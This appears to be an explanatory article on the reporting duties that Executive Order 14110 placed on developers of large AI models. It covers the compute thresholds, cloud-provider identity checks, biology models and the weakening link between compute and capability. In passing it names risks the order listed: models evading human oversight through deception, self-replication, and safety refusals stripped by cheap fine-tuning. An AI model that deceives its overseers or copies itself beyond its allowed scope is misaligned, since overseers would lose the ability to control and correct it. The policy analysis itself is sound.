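# Reporting-only duties for dual-use foundation models in United States policy

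## What did the 2023 executive order require AI developers to report?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging directive on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 required developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government what they were training, who held the finished models, and what their tests had found. It imposed no duty on them beyond reporting. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

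A foundation model is an AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that is trained on very broad data and can be put to many uses. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cited 3.14 × 10^23 operations for the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Red-team testing is a structured attempt to find a model's flaws, its dangerous capabilities or ways to misuse it, usually by people acting as attackers.

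An executive order is a written instruction from the President to executive branch officials, and a president cannot use one to make new law for private companies. Morrison Foerster explained that an order can bind companies only if the Constitution or an Act of Congress gives the president that power. Biden cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industrial readiness for national defence, as his authority, but it was unclear from the start whether the Act allowed him to require reports on AI.

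Section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order required model developers only to report information to the government. A reporting duty leaves every decision about the model to the developer. A testing duty would require the developer to evaluate the model or let someone else evaluate it, and a licensing duty would make it illegal to train, release or export the model without the government's permission. The label "reporting-only tier" for Section 4.2's requirements is an analyst's phrase and does not appear in the order.

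### What developers owed

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require companies to supply the information. The deadline applied to Commerce, so developers did not have to report anything until the department required it. Commerce did so through a survey and later proposed a standing rule. Summaries of the order often blur this distinction. Morrison Foerster described the order as placing direct obligations on private actors, which is closer to its intended effect. The public database AGORA follows the wording more closely in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, which classifies the order as applying primarily to government.

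Under Biden's order, companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models" would have to report three classes of information "on an ongoing basis".

The order's first reporting requirement was that companies disclose any current or planned work on training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model, and the physical and digital measures they used to protect the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats. An intruder who alters the data or code during training can alter the finished model, and its users may have no way of noticing.

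Companies also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what measures protected them. Someone other than the owner may possess the weights, for instance when a partner or hosting company holds a copy. A government worried about theft needs to know where copies exist at least as much as who legally owns them.

The last class drew most of the attention. It required companies to report the results of red-team testing based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Companies also had to describe any measures they had taken to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's performance on those tests.

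NIST, however, had 270 days to write its guidance, which put the due date in late July 2024, about six months after Commerce's own deadline. The drafters filled the gap with an interim list. Until the guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing it had conducted on four subjects:

- whether the model lowers the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
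- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it can replicate or propagate itself.

This list is narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and deception of the people overseeing the model. A developer that tested in early 2024 whether its model could help with nerve agents had no express duty under this part of the order to report the results.

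### Computing clusters and the interim thresholds

The order separately required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report this, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. A computing cluster is a set of networked machines that can work together on one job, such as training a large model.

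The owner had to file this report even if it never trained a model. A firm that built an enormous data centre and rented it out would report the building and its capacity, but nothing about models. This gave the government a second way to learn about very large training runs, since a developer that didn't report one would still need machines that somebody had to declare.

How large is large? Section 4.2(b) left that to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce was to define the technical conditions for models and clusters and then update them regularly. Until it did, these interim thresholds applied:

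- for models in general, training compute above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, training compute above 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in machines that sit in a single data centre and share networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

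The order counts both floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) and integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), so developers could not avoid reporting by changing number format. Officials set the general threshold just above the computation used to train the models of the day, to catch the next generation. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. Tim Fist explained the difference in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published days after the signing. He wrote that narrow biology models were a fairly clear route to serious harm in the near term.

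The order's wording leaves unclear when a company planning a large model must report. The reporting duty covers planned activities and extends to companies that have only shown an intent to develop a model, but the interim threshold applies to any model that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, a company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations owes no report until the run passes 10^26, when the information about its plans is out of date. The sensible reading is that the planned run already counts, since otherwise the words about intent and planning would have little effect. The order does not state this explicitly, and it left Commerce to put the requirement into usable form.

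### A definition about capability, a trigger about compute

A larger difficulty comes from the definition in section 3(k). "Dual-use" is a term from export control for things with both civilian and military applications. Under the White House text, a dual-use foundation model has all of these features:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learned by predicting parts of its own training data and did not depend on human labels;
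- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or somebody could easily modify it to perform at a high level, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such a risk. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. Or it might permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The examples follow the words "such as", so the list is open, and a model with some other grave capability could also qualify. Paul Scharre, also writing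 in the CNAS notes of November 2023, called all three risks somewhat speculative at the time but observed that the best models already showed early forms of these abilities.

A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from reaching its unsafe capabilities. Scharre gave a good reason for this. Companies commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training for a few hundred dollars. The definition's words "could be easily modified" also cover this case.

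The order defines a dual-use foundation model by what it can do, but the interim reporting threshold is based on how much computation was used to train a model. The order does not explain how the two relate. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out that section 4.2(b) does not list being a dual-use foundation model as a condition for reporting, even though everything a developer must report under section 4.2(a) concerns such models. The firm thought the likely explanation was that any model above the compute threshold is necessarily a dual-use foundation model.

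The biology threshold shows that this cannot be right as a statement of fact about models, though it is a plausible account of what the drafters probably had in mind. A model trained on protein sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations exceeds that threshold, but it has not learned from broad data, is not applicable across a wide range of contexts, and may well have fewer than ten billion parameters, so it fails the definition on several counts. In a CNAS note, Fist describes narrow, application-specific models of this kind as the ones the lower threshold was meant to cover. If a model had to meet both the definition and the threshold, the biology threshold would cover almost nothing.

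The better reading, based on the word "potential", is that the compute threshold determined who had to report, while the definition explained why the government was concerned. Companies had to report on *potential* dual-use foundation models, and compute served as a proxy for potential because a regulator can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model that turns out to be useless for weapons, hacking or deception. If the compute threshold alone triggers the reporting duty, the company must still report. It does some paperwork and exposes some commercial secrets, and the government usefully learns that a very large model is not dangerous. If the model must also meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the company could argue that it does not have to report. It would then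 be judging its own case, and it could hardly know whether somebody could *easily modify* the model for such uses without testing that the order did not require.

Small, dangerous models were the more serious gap. A general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters that gave a novice real help with a pathogen would have met every element of the definition. But if it was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the general threshold, its developer would have had nothing to report under the interim conditions, even if the developer knew about the capability. A model with the same capability but only five billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition as well. Commerce could have covered more of these models by changing the technical conditions, but any numerical threshold would still have missed some. Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive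 Order* (2023), warned its clients that agency discretion could widen the scope in this way, and advised them to get guidance from the government on how it would apply the definition.

### Results of tests, without a duty to test

Developers had to report the results of their tests. The order did not make them run any.

The interim wording covers "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four subjects, so a company that had conducted none could truthfully report none and comply in full. The permanent wording, which applies after NIST's guidance, is less clear. It covers the results of any developed model's performance in relevant testing, so "any" modifies the model, not the testing. A reader could fairly conclude that the drafters expected every such model to be tested.

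Neither section 4.2(a)(i) nor the neighbouring section on NIST's guidelines obliges developers to conduct red-team tests. The first required companies to provide "information, reports, or records", and the second gives the guidelines' purpose as to "enable" developers to conduct the tests.

Section 4.2 required developers to report the results of red-team tests but did not require them to run the tests, a distinction many readers missed at the time. Covington wrote in the week of the signing that the order "requires red-teaming and the reporting of information", although the firm's itemised list on the same page correctly described a duty to supply information about results. The order's statement of principles may have contributed to the confusion. In section 2, which sets out policy to guide federal agencies, Biden wrote that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized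 evaluations", along with mechanisms to mitigate risks before systems are used. This can be mistaken for a requirement that developers test their models.

Section 4.2 also required companies to describe the security measures protecting their model weights, but it set no minimum standard, so a company with weak protections could meet this requirement by describing them accurately. The section did not require anyone outside the company to check test results or repeat tests. Companies reported to the "Federal Government" (no particular office, as Covington pointed out), and the public had no right under the section to see the reports.

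The order did not bar a developer from releasing a model that had produced bad test results. If a developer had reported that its new model substantially helped non-experts make a biological weapon, and that its attempts to fix the problem had failed, it would have met its duty under section 4.2 and could have released the model the next day. An official who wanted to block the release would have needed some other legal authority. Within days of the order, Scharre pointed out that it did not specify what would happen if the government judged a company's safety measures inadequate, and that it did not require approval before deployment.

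The order did not require developers to test their models, and the effect of this omission depended on the developer. Morrison Foerster noted that many leading AI companies had already agreed to make voluntary disclosures about safety and security. For those already testing their models, the order made this sharing mandatory. Section 4.2 would not have pushed a newcomer without a testing programme to start one, and on paper, developers that tested less had less to report.

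### The plan for cloud providers

These requirements concerned developers that Commerce could find and question. Section 4.2(c) addressed foreign companies that rent American machines, which are harder to identify. Infrastructure as a service, the legal term for the basic kind of cloud computing, means renting processing power and storage from a provider. United States firms held at least 70 per cent of that market in 2023, according to Fist (CNAS), so a reporting duty on them would reach much foreign AI development.

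The plan had a different legal basis from the developer reports. In his message to Congress, the White House's *House Document 118-75*, Biden tied it to a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which allows the president to use powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Biden's drafters also built on the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), an order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers that Trump had signed on his last full day in office in January 2021.

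Under section 4.2(c), Commerce had 90 days to propose regulations that would make American cloud providers report whenever a foreign person dealt with them to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers that refused to pass on the same information. Under the interim test, a model was covered only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Fist pointed out that a foreign developer could therefore avoid being reported by training for longer on a smaller cluster. At the 30 per cent utilisation he regarded as typical, a cluster at the threshold takes about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations, and one half that size takes about 77 days.

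The Commerce Department's export-control arm published its proposal on 29 January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft rule, which AGORA reproduces as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, was much more specific than anything in the order. A provider would have 15 days from a covered transaction to report:

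- the customer's name, address and means of payment;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run, and its expected start and end dates;
- the type of AI chip in use;
- the customer's security practices for model weights, including any breaches in the previous four years.

Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Providers would also have to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including those that did not train AI. The proposal went beyond reporting by giving the Commerce Secretary power to restrict or prohibit accounts linked to malicious cyber activity. Foreign customers without such links would still not need permission for a large training run.

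The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) set 29 April 2024 as the deadline for comments. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but argued that the measures would be ineffective. Some respondents to a 2021 consultation had already told the Bureau that savvy attackers would evade identity checks. That objection applies more to hackers who rent a server for an afternoon than to a company that needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks, because a customer of that size is hard to disguise.

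Commerce had not finalised the rule by March 2025, when AGORA's copy still listed it as a proposal. By then Trump had rescinded the 2023 order that called for the training-run reports, though the identity checks also rested on an order he had issued in 2021. Later, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still called for requiring providers to verify their customers and report on them to federal authorities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese entities could still legally rent restricted American computing, even in data centres inside the United States.

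On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a stronger measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security does not currently count cloud services as exports. The bill, which still needed the Senate's approval, would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled chips and issue licences for it. Biden's plan for the same foreign customers had relied mainly on identity checks and reports.

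## Which models and computing clusters did the thresholds catch?

A developer can estimate whether a planned model will cross the 10^26-operation threshold. For large language models, the usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four more are used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

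A model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens, reaches the general threshold of 10^26 (6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13). So does a model with half the parameters and twice the data. A model with ten billion parameters, trained on about 1.67 trillion tokens, reaches the biological threshold of 10^23. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation.

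AI chips multiply and add in a single step, so a company could have counted the pair as one operation and halved its total. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ruled this out in the proposal it published in the Federal Register (2024) by counting each pair as two operations.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the run achieves. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a company would need about 530,000 of them to reach 10^26 in that week.

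Outsiders often have neither set of numbers. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute, estimates compute from published parameters, data or hardware where it can. When a developer discloses too little, it estimates from test scores, using models of known compute as a guide. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are good enough for spotting trends but poor for enforcing a threshold, because a model that used 7 × 10^25 operations could easily appear to have used 1.5 × 10^26.

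### What a cluster at the threshold could do

A computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at that speed. Real training runs lose time while chips wait for data or recover from faults, and at 40 per cent utilisation the same job takes about 29 days.

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when Biden signed the order, peaks at just under 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need roughly 101,000 of them to reach the threshold of 10^20. With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, and about 51,000 would be enough. The order did not specify a number format, so a firm with 60,000 H100s could have argued that it had nothing to report. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so around 40,000 would reach the threshold.

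Companies have since built much larger clusters. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, about seven times the cluster threshold. A developer using the whole site for one training run at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 10^26 operations in just over four days.

The interim definition had its own weakness, because it covered only machines in a single data centre. OpenAI needed more than one for GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that the necessary computing power "was not available as part of one cluster", according to a transcript excerpt in the web notes *GPT 4.5*. Two linked sites, each running at 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would both have fallen below the threshold, even though a developer using them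 together could have trained a reportable model in a few weeks. The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site wording.

### Who was over 10^26

In September 2024 BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. The range is strangely wide given that BIS had sent companies a mandatory survey eight months earlier, though BIS may have been protecting confidential answers. It also wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so most of the companies it had in mind probably owned large clusters or were planning larger models.

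The public estimates agree with BIS on that last point. The figures below are from Epoch AI, which also rated its confidence in each one.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Multiple of 10^26 | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 | High precision |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High precision |
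| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 | Not graded |

Grok 3 was the first model in the database trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out about a month after Trump rescinded the order, so on the public evidence, no company released a model above the general threshold while the reporting duty existed.

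Companies could still have had something to report, because the duty also covered planned training. A run the size of Grok 3's takes about 133 days on a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, and more than two months on a cluster twice as fast. xAI must therefore have planned the model, and very probably did much of the training, while the order was in force. The threshold worked roughly as its drafters intended, catching the next generation of models early.

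Two entries in the table are less certain than they appear. Epoch AI's notes on Claude Opus 4 give a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. GPT-4.5 may have been well above it. In a later newsletter, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, whose training cost it put at around $500 million. If both companies paid similar prices for computing, a model that cost even half as much as Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The order was meant to give the government this information, but only OpenAI has it.

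In May 2025 Epoch AI expected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, has 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and its aggressive scenario has 80 and 528. These projections count only notable, publicly announced models that involved a new training run, so they exclude secret models and later versions built on the same base model. A regulator that counted every variant would find far more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

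There seems to be no comparable public estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The institute's *Data Insights* summaries rank OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against its rivals on mathematics and software engineering but give no figure for its training compute. It would be surprising if the leading models of 2026 were all below 10^26, given how much larger the clusters have become, but this is only an inference from the hardware.

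### The lower threshold for biology

Models trained on protein or DNA sequences are much smaller than chatbots. The largest one discussed in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written soon after the order, was trained with less than a hundredth of the computation set by the general threshold of 10^26 operations. That threshold alone would have covered none of these models, and the drafters thought them dangerous enough to need a separate threshold a thousand times lower.

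That model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about one trillion protein tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the biological threshold. As a rough check, the 768 A100 chips its developers used between 18 January and 30 June 2023 could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time. The estimate therefore implies that the chips ran at about 18 per cent of capacity, which is low but plausible if they were sometimes idle or doing other work.

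When Epoch AI first checked the threshold against real models, its one example of a protein model above the threshold came from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, whom American reporting rules could not cover. More than a dozen other protein models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

The American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in June 2024. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University says a later model, Evo 2, was trained with 2.25 × 10^24 operations and is double the size of ESM3's largest version. If "size" means compute, ESM3 used about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, eleven times the threshold. That makes it the clearest public example of an American model that passed either of the order's model thresholds while the order was in force. EvolutionaryScale still might not have had to file under the proposed rule, because BIS left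 biological models to a separate survey.

Evo 2 came out in February 2025, too late for the order to apply to it. Its training compute was more than 22 times the threshold. For a model with 40 billion parameters, that much compute implies about 9.4 trillion tokens of training data.

Nobody has a full count of the biology models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's database lists 361 biology models but has compute estimates for only 163. In early 2024, Epoch reported that training compute in the field was growing eight- to tenfold a year. Its later analysis found that growth for protein language models had slowed in 2021 to about 3.7-fold a year, so the threshold would have gone out of date more slowly than the early figures suggested.

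A bigger problem is that the order did not define "primarily" in "primarily biological sequence data". If it means more than half, a developer could avoid the threshold by adding other text to the training data. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a scientific language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein and gene databases. Biological data made up a minority of its training data, so the threshold probably did not cover it.

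A developer could train a general model on every known protein sequence, use a hundred times the compute of the biological threshold, and owe no report, because the sequences would be a minority of the training data. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated the known stock of protein sequences at about seven billion. If the average sequence had 200 amino acids and each amino acid took one token, the entire stock would come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14 per cent of the training data.

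Deleting the word would have made the rule too broad. Epoch AI had found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations by 2024. Most were language models, and the scientific text they were trained on is bound to contain some genetic sequences, so a rule covering any biological data might have caught nearly all 81. A better rule would have set a threshold for the absolute amount of biological data, such as a number of sequence tokens, regardless of the model's other training data.

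There is a case for watching these biological models closely despite their small size. Villalobos and Atanasov, who compiled Epoch AI's expanded biology database, found that fewer than 3 per cent of the models had any safeguards against misuse, although the most capable ones, including ESM3, tended to have more. Most developers also publish the model weights, so they would have had little to report in response to the order's questions about protecting them. The Center for Health Security argues that a very small number of biological models pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems and deserve government evaluation.

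### Does compute track danger?

The case for compute thresholds starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting their data. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, and more capable models usually have more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler, who wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, say each of these links is imperfect, so compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

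Supporters defend compute thresholds despite their flaws, mostly for practical reasons. A company can calculate compute cheaply before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A company that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Better measures cost too much or come too late, since nobody can test what a model can do before it exists or count its users before its release.

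Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify the few models that deserve attention, and that evaluations of those models should then determine what safety measures each one needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, similarly treats the threshold as a trigger for reporting and evaluations. Environmental regulators use thresholds in a similar way. In Heim and Koessler's example, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level before it does a thorough risk assessment.

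In a 2024 critique quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and dismissed fixed numerical limits as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some real problems but misdescribed the regulations, which mostly use compute to decide who should be examined more closely.

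The argument that a compute threshold is only a first filter is reasonable for the executive order. Crossing its threshold of 10^26 operations led only to a report, so no one was relying on the threshold to mitigate risk. But a first filter is useful only if it catches the right models. If the most capable models fall below the threshold, they never get a closer look, however well the rest of the system works.

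Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The concern about open source looks weak for the general threshold. Almost half of the large models in the Epoch AI survey had downloadable weights, but most of those had used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, at most a hundredth of the amount that triggers a report. Even Llama 3.1 405B, from one of the richest companies in the world, used less than half that amount. The concern is stronger for biology, where the threshold is low and many developers are academic groups.

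Her complaint about missed models was the better one, and the next year bore it out.

### Getting more from less training

Pre-training, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict huge amounts of data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the computing power used in pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total and developers repeat it so often that measuring every round would be burdensome.

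That advice is now outdated. According to Epoch AI, most developers spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training until around September 2024, when new techniques for training "reasoning models" changed the balance. These models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. It warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies from one test to another.

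A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations of pre-training, three times the reporting threshold, could now be just as capable with 3 × 10^25, plus perhaps 3 × 10^24 of post-training. That total is about a third of the threshold.

Something like this happened with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If the table's figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 used fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the most prominent AI release of the year would have required no report as a finished model. If GPT-4.5 actually used 2 or 3 × 10^26,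 GPT-5 could have been above or below that threshold.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5, as the larger model, would have been more likely to trigger a report. More broadly, Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is 6.3 × 10^25, so for most of that period a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the best models.

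Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, but it took only about a year. They may still be right over a longer period. Epoch AI argued that developers would soon run out of easy gains from post-training, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra is now out, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction without a compute estimate.

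BIS's proposed rule counted reinforcement learning, because it defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning. But it remains unclear whether a company had to add the stages together. The duty attached to "any AI model training run using more than" 10^26 operations, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have claimed two separate runs, each below the threshold. BIS could have fixed this with one sentence. The EU AI Act's recitals, for example, refer to the cumulative compute across all such activities before deployment.

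Compute used after training is harder to deal with. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could use extra run-time compute to make a model below the threshold match models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". It reproduces test results that kept improving as run-time compute increased 10,000-fold. However, older models may make poor use of so much extra compute, and someone has to pay for it each time. A regulator can't simply add run-time compute to the total, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some other systems.

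Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a different gap in what the thresholds count. The small model gets some of the benefit of the large model's training, but its total excludes the operations used for that training. Epoch AI raises the question of whether to count such operations when a model trains on synthetic data, but leaves it open. The omission matters more when the large model belongs to someone else, because an American company that made both models would already have reported a large model above the threshold.

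Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. No compute threshold can keep up with that spread, but a reporting rule only needs to alert the government when a dangerous capability first appears, which leaves most of a year to prepare. A compute threshold gives that warning as long as new capabilities appear first in the largest models. The reasoning models are worrying because, on Epoch AI's estimates, they reached the frontier without being the largest.

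### Counting dollars instead of operations

One response is to regulate developers by size or spending. Compute already tracks spending to some extent. Heim and Koessler estimate that, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in rented chips and a run of 10^25 costs $7 million. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about $100 million per 10^26 operations. A threshold on the cost of a single run would therefore catch much the same models and have the same weakness that GPT-5 exposed.

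A rule covering any company that spent over $1 billion a year on AI research would have caught OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025, with no need to settle what counts as a training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose figures rest on projections reported in the press. Over the same period, the final training run of its flagship model probably shrank. The money went into experiments, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 when those are included.

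A spending rule would miss a small biology laboratory with one dangerous model, catch companies whose models are harmless, and invite disputes over which costs and subsidiaries to include. Cloud providers can verify a customer's use of chips but not its accounts. The most sensible design probably combines the two measures, using spending to decide which companies must report and a lower compute threshold to cover everyone else. California's later law pairs 10^26 operations with a revenue test for its heavier duties. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users, as the EU does for online platforms with 45 million or more, though users can be counted only after a model is released.

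### The price of a wrong threshold

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that setting the threshold wrong matters very little for a duty to register or report. Some companies do more paperwork than the regulator intended, but the government learns far more about frontier AI development. A rule that stopped companies from deploying certain models would need much more careful cost-benefit analysis.

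This argument is convincing for models that the thresholds catch unnecessarily. BIS estimated that its proposed rule would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, which is trivial for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. However, reporting also puts valuable secrets in a government database, where somebody could steal them.

The lightness of the duty is a much less convincing defence of the threshold when models are missed. If a model with dangerous abilities falls below the threshold, the government learns nothing about it. That loss is worse in a system that only collects reports, because it has no tests or licences to fall back on.

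A light duty therefore calls for a low threshold. Heim and Koessler likewise argue that, all else equal, stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds. The two main regimes of 2024 did the opposite. The United States asked only for reports and set its threshold at 10^26, while the EU AI Act requires evaluations, risk mitigation and incident reports at a threshold of 10^25.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were above the European threshold of 10^25, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from twelve developers, seven of them American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. If the United States had used the European threshold, a federal agency could have managed reports from seven companies, and those reports would have covered GPT-4, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the other leading American models that the 10^26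 threshold missed.

The threshold would still have needed regular revision, and it is not obvious in which direction. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips also bring more and smaller developers over it each year, which favours raising it. BIS seems to have leaned towards raising it, since it noted that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". Limiting that number was the wrong priority for a duty that consists of filling in forms.

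## How did the Commerce Department collect reports, and what would its 2024 rule have changed?

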